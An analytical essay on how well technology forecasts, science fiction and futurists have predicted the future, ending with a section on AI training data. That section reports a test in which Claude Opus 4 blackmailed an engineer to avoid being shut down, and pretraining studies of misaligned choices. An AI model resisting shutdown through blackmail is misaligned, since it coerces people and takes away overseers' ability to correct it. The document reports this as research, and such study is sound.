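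Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, also did best in all three of the consultancy's studies. In 2018 they had a hit rate of 48%, compared with 16% for forecasts from experts. But this gap may reflect a few documents more than the methods behind them. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, the one that predicted "high-IQ machines". The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, and one of these, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, supplied half the successes. Without it, the hit rate for quantitative forecasts falls to 19 of 52, or 37%, about the same as for forecasts from models.

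Quantitative methods can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Wagenvoort (2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis on technology forecasting, finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to a technology's early growth, and Wagenvoort shows that the standard fitting method underestimates the final level. Modis's forecast for internet use was also too low.

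Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This pattern did not recur in the 2018 sample, where only 19 of 58 events predicted by experts had happened at any date, compared with 52 of 78 predicted from quantitative trends. The RAND report may again explain the result, but there is little evidence for the distinction Fye and colleagues drew.

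Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. *Futurism's Track Record* records a different impression from someone who had looked up many old technology predictions, which was that futurists are good at judging what is feasible but expect it too soon. The apparent conflict probably arises because Mullins's calculation leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts, since nobody can measure a timing error for an event that hasn't happened. Many of those forecasts predicted a technology that is now overdue, and including them would make the forecasters look considerably more optimistic.

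### Why computing did better, and whether AI is similar

The trends that Albright credits for computing's lead also reinforced themselves, because falling costs let more people experiment, and what they learned and contributed kept the trends going. New Space Economy adds that forecasters can extrapolate from long series of measurements in computing, but not in technologies that depend on regulation, infrastructure or public funding.

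The gap may also exist because the tests favour computing. A working sensor or program can be much cheaper to build than a new aircraft, so it may reach Kott and Perconti's threshold sooner even if both ideas are equally sound. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious", and Fye and colleagues could not explain it from their data either.

AI can reasonably be grouped with computing, because it runs on the same hardware and because robots and autonomous systems, the closest category to AI in Fye and colleagues' study, were among the better-predicted technologies. But the advantage probably applies most to forecasts of quantities with a steady trend, such as the price of computation or the size of the largest training run. To predict when AI will gain a particular ability, a forecaster also has to know how much computation that ability requires, which the trend doesn't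 show.

Even a forecast about a quantity can fail on timing. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page grades the report's annual forecasts for the following twelve months. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This had not happened a year later, so the forecast counted as a miss, although it came true soon afterwards. The 30% rule would have allowed less than four extra months. A forecaster who had expected the same thing within five years would have scored a hit with a less precise idea of the trend. The report defends its strict deadline, which is reasonable if the purpose is to test timing, but a string of one-year misses is weak evidence that the forecasters have the direction wrong.

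Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which makes it harder to forecast than a price or an ability. Wise found that Americans predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record* likewise gives the impression that forecasters had little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Mullins's results only partly fit this pattern. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest hit rate of the six subjects, at 17 of 91, but forecasts about population had the highest, at 56 of 135. Population changes slowly, and most of the adults of 2000 were already alive when the forecasters of the 1970s made their predictions, whereas forecasters of a new technology's economic effects have no comparable information to start from.

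## The dispute over Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and the professional futurists

Two evaluations published in 2022 scored individual authors and reached opposite conclusions. In Arb Research's count for Karnofsky, 44% of the clearly right or wrong long-range predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had come true. Karnofsky calls that record "fine". Luu scored professional futurists and found none with a hit rate above about 10%. He thinks the three writers' record looks fine only because Karnofsky repeatedly rounded doubtful results up.

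### How Arb chose and scored the predictions

Karnofsky wanted authors who had written about things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably given them some thought. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were and used those names. Before settling on them, he glanced at a few of their predictions to check that they were relevant, but he says he did not try any other authors and discard them.

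Choosing the Big Three for their fame avoids the crudest kind of selection, though perhaps not all of it. Chris-Lons, commenting on Karnofsky's LessWrong post, suggested that science fiction writers lose their standing if their imagined futures come to look ridiculous, and gave C. S. Lewis's space trilogy as an example. If so, the Big Three would owe some of their fame to foresight. Another commenter, Bezzi, pointed out that Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science and was a well-known futurologist, which makes him a doubtful stand-in for an ordinary thoughtful person.

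Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. They took what they could find in digital form, so the sample was not random. They then searched the files for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand, dropped those unrelated to technology, and scored the rest with help from contractors.

Arb used three levels of correctness, which Spicer later borrowed: 2 points for "unambiguously right", 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 0 for "unambiguously wrong". It also sorted the predictions by how close they were to pure technology. Some concerned only what technology would be able to do, while others concerned its interaction with the economy or with culture. Finally, the scorers guessed how far each prediction had departed from what people believed at the time:

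1. Already generally known
2. The consensus among experts
3. Speculative, but in line with a trend
4. Ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. Prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so many of the horizons in the sample are estimates. Karnofsky's figures cover resolved predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years.

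### The counts

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous cases left out | Hit rate, ambiguous cases counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases. Arb's own points, with half credit for each ambiguous case, would give similar results, with Asimov at 45%, Clarke at 47% and Heinlein at 34%. The bottom row mostly reflects Clarke's record, because he made 71% of the predictions.

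Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad, and Clarke somewhere in between, with a hit rate like Asimov's but less striking successes. The overall hit rates don't establish this ranking. If Asimov and Heinlein had been equally good at predicting, a gap as large as the one between Asimov's 44% and Heinlein's 32% would still appear about one time in six, even if every prediction were independent. Karnofsky relies more on the predictions themselves, and quotes examples of each writer's hits and misses.

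| Writer | Scored correct | Scored incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov, writing in 1964 about 2014 | Only uncrewed ships will have landed on Mars, but a crewed expedition will be in preparation | Even ground vehicles will increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface |
| Clarke | From 1964: satellites will let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they are | From 1960: factories running on fusion power will extract magnesium, copper and other metals from the sea |
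| Heinlein | By 2000 people will know a great deal about how the brain functions | Cancer, the common cold and tooth decay will all be conquered |

Asimov's prediction about Mars is detailed and could easily have been wrong in either direction. He also expected people to study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens, a prediction Karnofsky thinks would have been impressive even in 2004.

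Clarke's success is harder to judge. People can now reach their friends as he described, but mobile phones connect them mainly through masts and cables, not satellites. Clarke added that someone might run a business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London, and Karnofsky takes this to mean only making business calls.

Heinlein's failed prediction that the common cold would be cured contradicts another he made, that people would probably still be looking for a cure. Karnofsky admired the second prediction until he came across the first. An author who makes both predictions about the same period is sure to get one right, so he has a 50% hit rate even if he knows nothing about the subject.

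In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the three writers not great but not terrible, and adds that "maybe doing futurism works fine". Karnofsky accepts "mediocre" for the group but rejects "hopeless". He says "fine" has no clear numerical standard, and that others could look at the same predictions and disagree.

### Technology and difficulty

The totals hide large differences between kinds of prediction. The next table again excludes ambiguous cases. The figures for economic and cultural effects, and for easier predictions, come from subtracting Karnofsky's subsets from his totals.

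| Kind of prediction | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| What technology will be able to do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Technology's interaction with the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficulty 1 to 3 | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
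| Difficult, purely technological and clearly dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

All three writers predicted technology better than its interaction with society, the pattern Wise had found in older predictions. Scientific American attributes some of Asimov's misses to a lack of will and political resistance rather than missing technology. These misses include his predictions of large solar power stations in the desert and a worldwide campaign for birth control.

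Asimov's 73% success rate for pure technology depends on leaving out eight ambiguous predictions. If they count as failures, the rate falls to 48%. In the strictest group, counting four ambiguous predictions as failures lowers his rate from 83% (5 of 6) to 50% (5 of 10).

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on how difficult the predictions were, and he thinks Asimov's in particular were far from obvious. But Asimov and Clarke have higher hit rates on the predictions that Arb rated as difficult than on the easier ones, the reverse of what a good measure of difficulty should produce. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, but hindsight could also have caused it. The scorers knew the outcomes, and the scale's top grade is "prescient", a word people normally use for a prediction that came true.

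Heinlein did about as well as the other two on the easier predictions. His low score comes from the difficult ones, where only 1 of his 17 came true, compared with 10 of Asimov's 21. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in Asimov's favour only about once in 200 times. Karnofsky describes Heinlein as predicting outlandish things about space travel and then ruling out things that are probably impossible anyway, such as time travel. If the scorers tended to rate outlandish predictions as difficult when they failed and commonplace ones as easy when they came true, their ratings would explain part of the gap between Heinlein and Asimov.

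Karnofsky disagrees with Arb's decision to move Clarke's prediction about contacting friends out of the difficult group by lowering it to a 3. He finds it more impressive than any of the predictions that kept a 4. An anonymous commenter on Karnofsky's post proposed checking what sceptics said about each prediction when it was made and whether their reasons held up.

### Luu's evaluation of the futurists

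Luu wanted to learn which ways of predicting work, to help judge people who now make claims about the next 10 to 50 years and have no record yet. Three people on Wikipedia's list of futurists had made enough clear predictions for Luu to calculate the percentage that were correct: Michio Kaku (3%), Ray Kurzweil (7%) and Patrick Dixon (10%). Buckminster Fuller, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill had made only a few predictions that were specific enough and already due, and Luu found none of those predictions correct. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were mostly too vague to score. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that Luu had found the futurists' record "overall quite bad", contrary to Karnofsky and Arb.

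According to Luu, the futurists failed in similar ways. They applied one or two large ideas to every subject, knew too little about each subject to notice where the idea broke down, and rarely examined their earlier mistakes. For example:

- Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but he also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, which would have made the extra lines pointless.
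- Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) extended a series of rising travel speeds, from 100 miles per hour on land in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, shortly before the rise stopped.
- Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions*, yet expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020. He gave great weight to technologies that he thought of as "quantum", and assumed that computers using light, molecules or DNA would take over when silicon reached its limits.
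- O'Neill criticised earlier futurists for underestimating space travel, then corrected so far in the other direction that he expected many space colonies by about 2010.

The people whom Luu added from memory did much better. In 2004 Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9. Microsoft's leaders wrote internal memos in the 1990s that later became public in a court case. The memos can't be given a hit rate because their predictions had no firm dates, but Luu finds their picture of the future uncannily accurate. For example, the leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and could grow more important than any operating system.

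Luu thinks these people succeeded because they knew their field in detail, had access to a great deal of information through their companies, and criticised themselves when they were wrong. The Microsoft memos, for example, discuss the company's own misjudgements, such as underestimating how badly a lack of backward compatibility would hurt its OS/2 operating system. Luu read Tetlock's *Superforecasting* only after finishing nearly all the evaluation, and saw the same pattern in the book's accurate forecasters, who dug into the particulars of a question and distrusted single explanations.

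Other evidence supports this only in part. In Tetlock's long-range forecasts, specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and Wise found that expertise in a subject didn't help at all. Luu also gives a counterexample from Microsoft itself. Steve Ballmer, a later chief executive with equally good information, said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. Deep knowledge may be necessary for such predictions, but it is not enough. The sample is also only nine predictions, so a score of 4.5 is compatible with a long-run hit rate anywhere between about a quarter and three quarters.

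### Vague statements and near misses

Luu's main complaint is that Arb counts statements as successes when they were hardly predictions. One entry that Arb marked as unambiguously right consists of questions about computers in professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable, so no outcome could have made it wrong. Luu would also exclude statements that something already under way would become somewhat more important. One example is the statement that by 2019 waste and pollution would be more apparent and people would be trying harder to deal with them.

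Arb's data collector, who writes as technicalities, conceded part of this in the comments under Karnofsky's post, agreeing that most of the entries are "extremely far" from forecasting questions that resolve cleanly.

Loose wording did not always help the writers, however. Clarke introduced his factories with "one can imagine, perhaps", and Arb still scored them as a failure. Removing every such statement would eliminate some misses as well as some hits, so the hit rate would fall only if vague statements were hits more often than the rest. They probably were, since a vague claim is easier to satisfy, but neither Luu nor Arb counted how many hits and misses were vague.

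The commenter simon, who examined Heinlein's entries most closely, found questionable verdicts both for and against him. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, although people first went into space in 1961. Technicalities replied that Heinlein meant space travel for the general public, because in the surrounding passage a couple discusses an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon. Simon checked a copy and agreed that the context favoured this reading, although Heinlein could have argued otherwise.

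They also disagreed about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, cash on delivery. The phrase suggested a cheap, ordinary consumer product to technicalities, but Simon took it to mean that the technology would be ready once somebody, perhaps a government, was willing to pay a very large bill.

A third entry went against Heinlein. He had predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this correct. When simon objected, technicalities changed it to "ambiguous" and offered a $10 reward, while simon thought it a complete miss. The difference matters because Karnofsky's rule excludes ambiguous predictions from the calculation, so a generous scorer can keep a failure from counting against an author without marking it correct.

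Luu would count near misses as failures, which is right for someone who wants to know how often to rely on an author's predictions as written. But Arb's middle category also includes statements that nobody can settle, which aren't misses. Arb's totals don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how many of the 69 cases Luu would count as failures. Under Luu's rule for near misses, the figure is between 37% and 44% if no other verdicts change.

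Karnofsky rounds up a little when he describes Asimov as getting about half of his predictions right and Heinlein as "closer to 35%", since the tables give 44% and 32%. These differences are too small to explain why he and Luu disagree. Karnofsky wants to refute the view that thoughtful people are clueless about the distant future, so he only needs to show that the writers made nonobvious predictions and were right fairly often. He deliberately didn't ask Arb to work out how confident they had been. Luu wants to know whether to believe an author's next prediction, and by that standard an author who is wrong more often than right isn't reliable enough, even if the record is far better than chance.

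### Comparing vague hits with precise forecasts

Luu also objects to how Karnofsky uses the result. Arb's report says that almost none of the predictions are of a named technology passing a stated measure by a stated year. Luu argues that a hit rate for such loose statements can't show that precise forecasts with dates and probabilities, including Karnofsky's own about AI, are reliable.

Karnofsky expects modern forecasts to be better because much more work went into them. In a comment on his post, the LessWrong writer johnswentworth guessed that long reports would do somewhat worse than the three novelists, since people who write for institutions try to look respectable as well as to be right. Technicalities replied that the novelists had a huge bias too, towards being entertaining. Neither had data, but the collections of official and think-tank forecasts suggest that careful work doesn't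 guarantee accuracy. Mullins's 16 serious documents had a hit rate of 35%, though Mullins applied a stricter rule about dates than Arb did.

Luu also doubts that adding probabilities helps when a forecaster has guessed the number that determines the result. David Johnston, commenting under Linch's post, partly disagreed. He argued that spreading probability as evenly as one's knowledge allows is useful even for someone who knows little, and that if the answer looks absurd, the person has probably left out something they knew. In the same thread, Zach Stein-Perlman thought that past futurists' track records should hardly affect anyone's view of a careful analysis, since a reader who knows enough can judge its reasoning directly.

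### How much of the gap comes from the rules

The three novelists have a pooled hit rate of 44%, compared with 10% for Dixon, the most accurate of the futurists Luu could score. Counting every ambiguous case as a failure lowers the novelists' rate to 37%, so the treatment of near misses explains at most 7 points of the 34-point gap.

The other 27 points could come from stricter verdicts or from real differences between the authors. Neither evaluator scored the other's subjects, so nobody can separate the two exactly, but two other cases suggest how much the scoring rule can matter. Luu scored Yegge's nine predictions in two ways. They get 50% when read as written, and between seven and eight out of nine (78% to 89%) with credit for being essentially right about the direction of change. Changing the rule alone therefore moved the score by 28 to 39 points. For Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, one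 set of ratings gives a success rate of about a quarter or of 3%, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

A different scoring rule could therefore close the whole gap, but it would have to be drastically different. Lowering the novelists' score from 37% to 10% would require changing 125 of Arb's 171 successes, nearly three quarters, to failures. Luu says that many of the successes should be counted as failures or excluded, but discusses only a few. Luu also accepts that the three writers still score significantly higher than the futurists when near misses count against them.

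Some of the difference between the novelists' and the futurists' records is probably real. Karnofsky complains that many of Clarke's predictions were about the details of how rockets might work, but Luu says the futurists lacked that kind of knowledge. The novelists' predictions also had more time to come true, since they looked at least 30 years ahead, while most of the predictions Luu scored from Kaku, Kurzweil and Dixon were for the next 25 years or so.

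An evaluator could settle much of this dispute by having the same raters score 50 randomly chosen predictions from each group, with the authors' names removed, once by Arb's rules and once by Luu's. Arb has published its full list with verdicts, and Luu has published verdicts on many of the futurists' predictions, so most of the texts have already been collected.

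## Whether fiction can be given a hit rate

Arb Research's count left out the fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Popular articles often credit novels and films with predicting inventions, but nobody appears to have published a full count of hits and misses for any large body of fiction. Several researchers have tried something narrower.

### Why stories are hard to score

Very few science fiction writers have claimed that the genre predicts the future, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Prediction* calls the idea a "widespread false belief". The magazine editor Hugo Gernsback wanted stories that pictured the future accurately, but very few of those he printed did. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding*, demanded more plausible science from his writers, but that only required them to describe things that could happen.

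Some authors are joking when they describe a future. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer recalls a parody about a research centre that spread absurd falsehoods, such as that processed cheese prevents cancer. The writer never expected the story's central idea to come true, and thinks most of the genre's successful predictions are also accidents. Other authors describe a future they want to prevent, and if the warning works, a scorer would have to mark the story wrong.

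It is also unclear how many predictions a story contains. A novel can mention a hundred imaginary devices without indicating which ones the author considers likely. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* sets aside his time machine, invisible man and Martian invasion as things that haven't "(yet)" happened, then praises his other predictions. Leaving out the Martians is sensible if Wells never expected them, but a scorer who does so for that reason also needs evidence that he expected the things that did happen.

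Dates in fiction tell readers when the story takes place. Vladimir Sorokin's novel *Day of the Oprichnik* (2006) describes an isolated Russia in 2027, but this doesn't commit him to any view about that year. Without a real deadline, an imaginary device can never be counted as a failed prediction, because someone could still build it later.

People who match stories to inventions already know which inventions came later. Popular Science's *7 science fiction inventions that became reality* credits Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) with foreseeing machine learning, because its characters realise that "computers" will supplant humanity. Butler wrote "machines", and changing the word to "computers" makes the match look much closer. The same list matches the first Soviet space station to an 1869 story in which a giant flywheel throws a brick sphere into orbit with people inside.

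### What a fair count would need

To calculate a hit rate for fiction, an evaluator would have to start with a defined body of works, such as every story that one magazine printed in 1946, including those never reprinted. Quartz instead chose 20 works whose predictions it thinks came true, which guarantees a hit rate of 100%.

Two readers would then list every device and event that did not exist when the story appeared, and write down what would count as a match before anyone looks for one. The readers can be truly ignorant of the outcomes only if the stories are new. For example, they could now list the devices in stories from 2026, and somebody else could score the lists in 2046.

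The evaluator also needs a comparison set of made-up devices, to measure how easily raters find a match for anything. One way to make it is to combine the purpose of one original device with the form of another. A wrist telephone and a kitchen robot might become a wrist cook and a telephone robot. Raters would judge the original and recombined devices together, without knowing which were which.

Suppose raters find a modern match for 30 of 100 devices from the stories and for 22 of 100 shuffled ones. The 30% hit rate would then mostly measure how loosely the raters match descriptions to inventions. The difference of eight matches could easily be chance in samples of this size.

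A larger gap would show that the authors' combinations were better than random ones, but not that the authors knew more than the engineers of their time. A University of Warwick page on science fiction attributes its successes to reasoned extrapolation from existing knowledge, not to remarkable prescience. To test that, the evaluator would have to check which devices specialists already expected.

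### Surveys and catalogues of imagined technology

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
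| Power over others | The machines turning against us |

The survey includes nonfiction as well as fiction, and it classifies hopes and fears instead of checking them against events, so it has no hits or misses. Cave and Dihal argue that these hopes and fears may have little to do with the real technology but can still affect how people build and regulate it.

*Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction*, by Olesia Maibakh of HSE University in Russia, presents the nearest thing to a full count. Its database covers more than 1,300 imagined products from more than 100 works by writers from 17 countries. A language model searched each book, then more than 20 people checked and classified the results. Each product received a score from 1 (least likely to be realised) to 5 (already exists).

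Several choices keep these scores from being a hit rate. Each work had to meet at least two of six tests of success, such as awards, bestseller lists and film adaptations, so forgotten books had little chance of inclusion. The model was instructed that every 100 pages should contain at least 5 to 10 technologies, which may have led it to pad its lists for books with few technologies and stop early in books with many. It was also instructed to rely only on the book, which cannot show whether anyone later built the devices in it.

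Among authors with at least ten products, Michael Crichton has the highest average score, 3.94 for 16 products. Maibakh suggests that this reflects Crichton's scientific background and his focus on the near future. The near-future focus may be enough to explain it, because the scale gives the top score to any product that exists, even if it already existed when the book came out. Neal Stephenson, with 105 products, isn't among the five highest-scoring authors. Maibakh thinks authors who imagine more technologies may include more speculative ones.

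Older catalogues are even less useful for estimating a hit rate. The Soviet engineer and writer Genrikh Altshuller made the first attempt to catalogue science fiction's technologies in 1964, according to Wikipedia's *List of existing technologies predicted in science fiction*. The Wikipedia list, as its title indicates, includes only successes. Kondrashov's *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?* reports that experts found 64 of Verne's 108 predictions fulfilled, or 59%. Kondrashov doesn't name the experts, list the predictions or explain how they were picked out of the novels, so nobody can check the figure. It is weaker evidence than The Wilson Quarterly's 80% for Wells's *Anticipations*, which Wells at least meant as a forecast.

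### Project Cassandra

The German Project Cassandra searched literature for signs of coming wars rather than for imagined devices. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of literature at the University of Tübingen, began it in 2017 with the Global Ethic Institute and the German defence ministry. It is based on the hypothesis that conflicts become visible in literature years before violence starts.

The researchers study a region's books and how people receive them, aiming to detect a conflict while it is still developing, over three to five years. Their indicators include recurring themes, censorship and the size of a book's audience. In *Project Cassandra* (2024), Wertheimer describes how they rate this material and plot it on a colour-coded "Conflict and Emotion Map" for decision-makers. They then propose stories that might counter the hostile ones.

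The project's approach is more sensible than treating novels as prophecy, because we can learn something about a society when its government bans a book or its public turns on the author, whatever happens in the plot. According to the project's own account, "Literature is not clairvoyance", and the project tries to show potentials instead of predicting particular events.

But the Global Ethic Institute's test cases include Kosovo and Serbia from 1970 to 1999 and Boko Haram in Nigeria from 2009 to 2019. The researchers already knew how these conflicts had developed when they analysed the texts. Neither organisation's account gives a hit rate or a number of false alarms.

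How well fiction predicts war depends heavily on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 regions go to war within five years, and recent novels from 8 of those 10 contain hostile themes. Someone who studies only the wars will find a warning in 80% of cases. But if novels from 63 of the 90 peaceful regions contain the same themes, then 71 regions show the warning sign and only 8 of them, or 11%, go to war, which is barely above the 10% rate for all regions.

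Wertheimer's examples have the same weakness. He quotes a newspaper's question, "If Tom Clancy knew, why not the EU?", about a thriller in which Russia plans to take Crimea. Clancy's earlier novels include a war between the United States and Japan and a Chinese invasion of Siberia, and neither followed. Wertheimer also discusses Akram Aylisli's *Stone Dreams*, a novel about massacres of Armenians that appeared in December 2012 and made its author an outcast in Azerbaijan. A scorer could match it to four days of fighting between Azerbaijani and Armenian forces in April 2016, within the project's time frame, or to the much larger war of 2020, which was outside it.

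For Ukraine, Wertheimer's *Literature as a seismograph for crisis* cites Serhij Zhadan's notes from his journeys to the war zone from summer 2014 onward. The notes may have helped readers understand the danger of a wider war, but the fighting had already started when Zhadan wrote them.

For a proper test, the researchers would have to publish a map and a probability for every region in advance, then compare their accuracy with that of ordinary conflict forecasts that use no literature.

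### Three early stories about machines

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms and depend on one vast machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company mass-produces artificial workers, who eventually revolt. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) takes place in a world where every home has a "logic", a networked machine that answers questions. One logic, Joe, begins helping people with anything they ask.

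| Story | Close to what happened | Wrong, or not true so far |
|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | People see and speak to each other through screens across the world | Humanity lives underground and believes it can't survive on the surface |
| | A lecturer addresses an audience whose members all stay at home | Airships provide long-distance travel |
| | People call up music and literature at the touch of a button | One machine supplies everyone's food and air, and its failure kills them |
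| *R.U.R.* | Companies sell robots as cheap labour | The robots have bodies of artificial living matter |
| | Governments use them in war | People stop having children |
| | | The robots kill every human except one |
| "A Logic Named Joe" | Home machines with screens and keyboards give news, weather, video calls and answers | The machines use relays, electrical switches that computers soon abandoned |
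| | Large buildings full of stored information serve them | A chance manufacturing fault gives one machine a will of its own |
| | Built-in blocks keep some information from users, and people get harmful advice when the blocks fail | Joe's answers always work, including his plans for perfect crimes, and unplugging him ends the trouble |

The table lists eight successes and nine failures, but 8 out of 17 is not a hit rate, because the totals depend on how a reader chooses and divides the predictions. Another reader could count Leinster's home machines as five successes, or add Forster's identical cities and state-approved parenthood to his failures. The robots' revolt has no deadline, so calling it wrong means only that it hasn't happened.

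Some successes were also easier than they look. In December 1878 *Punch* printed a cartoon of parents in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon through a screen on the wall, 30 years before Forster's story. In July 1945, eight months before Leinster's story appeared, the engineer Vannevar Bush described a desk that would store and retrieve a person's books and records. Leinster went further by connecting the machines and putting one in every home. His account of the blocks is the most impressive item in the table, because it concerns a problem that arises only once such machines exist.

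Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", but the idea of artificial servants is much older. Nearly 3,000 years ago, Homer described golden handmaidens who helped the god Hephaestus, as the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* points out.

These three stories are still in print partly because later readers recognised their own world in them. Even if we scored them carefully, we would learn little about how well the fiction of 1909, 1920 or 1946 in general anticipated the future.

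### When a story helps to cause what it describes

A story can also match later events because it influenced them. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple have hired science fiction writers to imagine products, according to Maibakh. If a company builds a product that its writer imagined, the match is little evidence of foresight, because the writer helped design the product.

The best-known case involves the physicist Leo Szilard and Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs". In his posthumously published recollections, *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts* (1978), Szilard says he read the novel in 1932 and was impressed, but regarded it as fiction and did not start wondering whether such things could happen. By his account, the idea of the nuclear chain reaction came to him in London in 1933, after he read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed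 the prospect of large-scale atomic power as "moonshine". This differs from a popular version of the story, in which he got the idea from Wells.

The novel influenced how Szilard handled his discovery more clearly than it influenced the discovery itself. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had shown him what it could lead to. Wells dedicated the book to *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged taking long passages from it. Unlike real atomic bombs, the ones in the novel go on exploding for weeks.

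Ideas often pass from nonfiction to fiction. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed growing embryos in artificial wombs in a 1923 book, and his friend Aldous Huxley used the idea in *Brave New World*. An evaluator who credited Huxley with the idea would have the wrong author. Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* traces this history through a series of more than 100 short books about the future from the 1920s and 1930s. The writers in the series foresaw mobile phones and space stations but not the electronic computer.

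To separate influence from foresight, an evaluator can ask whether the inventors knew the story, whether their plans borrowed details from it, and whether people who hadn't read it were working on the same thing. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 without drawing on Wells, so somebody would probably have developed the atomic bomb anyway.

### Stories in the training data of AI systems

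Stories about AI can now influence AI directly, because language models learn from text that includes novels and film plots about machines that turn on people. If this text makes models misbehave, the stories will come true partly because people wrote them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

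Interest in the question grew after tests in which models faced fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, though no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour. On this view, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in stories it had learned from.

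They offer two kinds of evidence. First, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character Anthropic had trained. Second, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

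This shows that good examples can reduce the behaviour, but bad stories may not have caused it. Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result from a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical dilemmas. These cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The researchers also blame Anthropic's safety training, which was almost entirely chat and had not prepared the model to use tools.

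Tice and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, far fewer than leading systems have. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The documents added to the training text covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions but not those in the rest.

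| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the added documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly reduced misaligned choices, including on the held-out questions. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training data, including news and research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from stories. The added documents were also a mix of science fiction, research papers, news articles and textbook chapters.

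The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker than the evidence that good ones help. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean only that the model lost a slight tendency towards good behaviour, since random answers would be misaligned 50% of the time. The rise also did not extend to the held-out questions. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues do report lasting harm from some other ways of adding such documents, when they added them late in training. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

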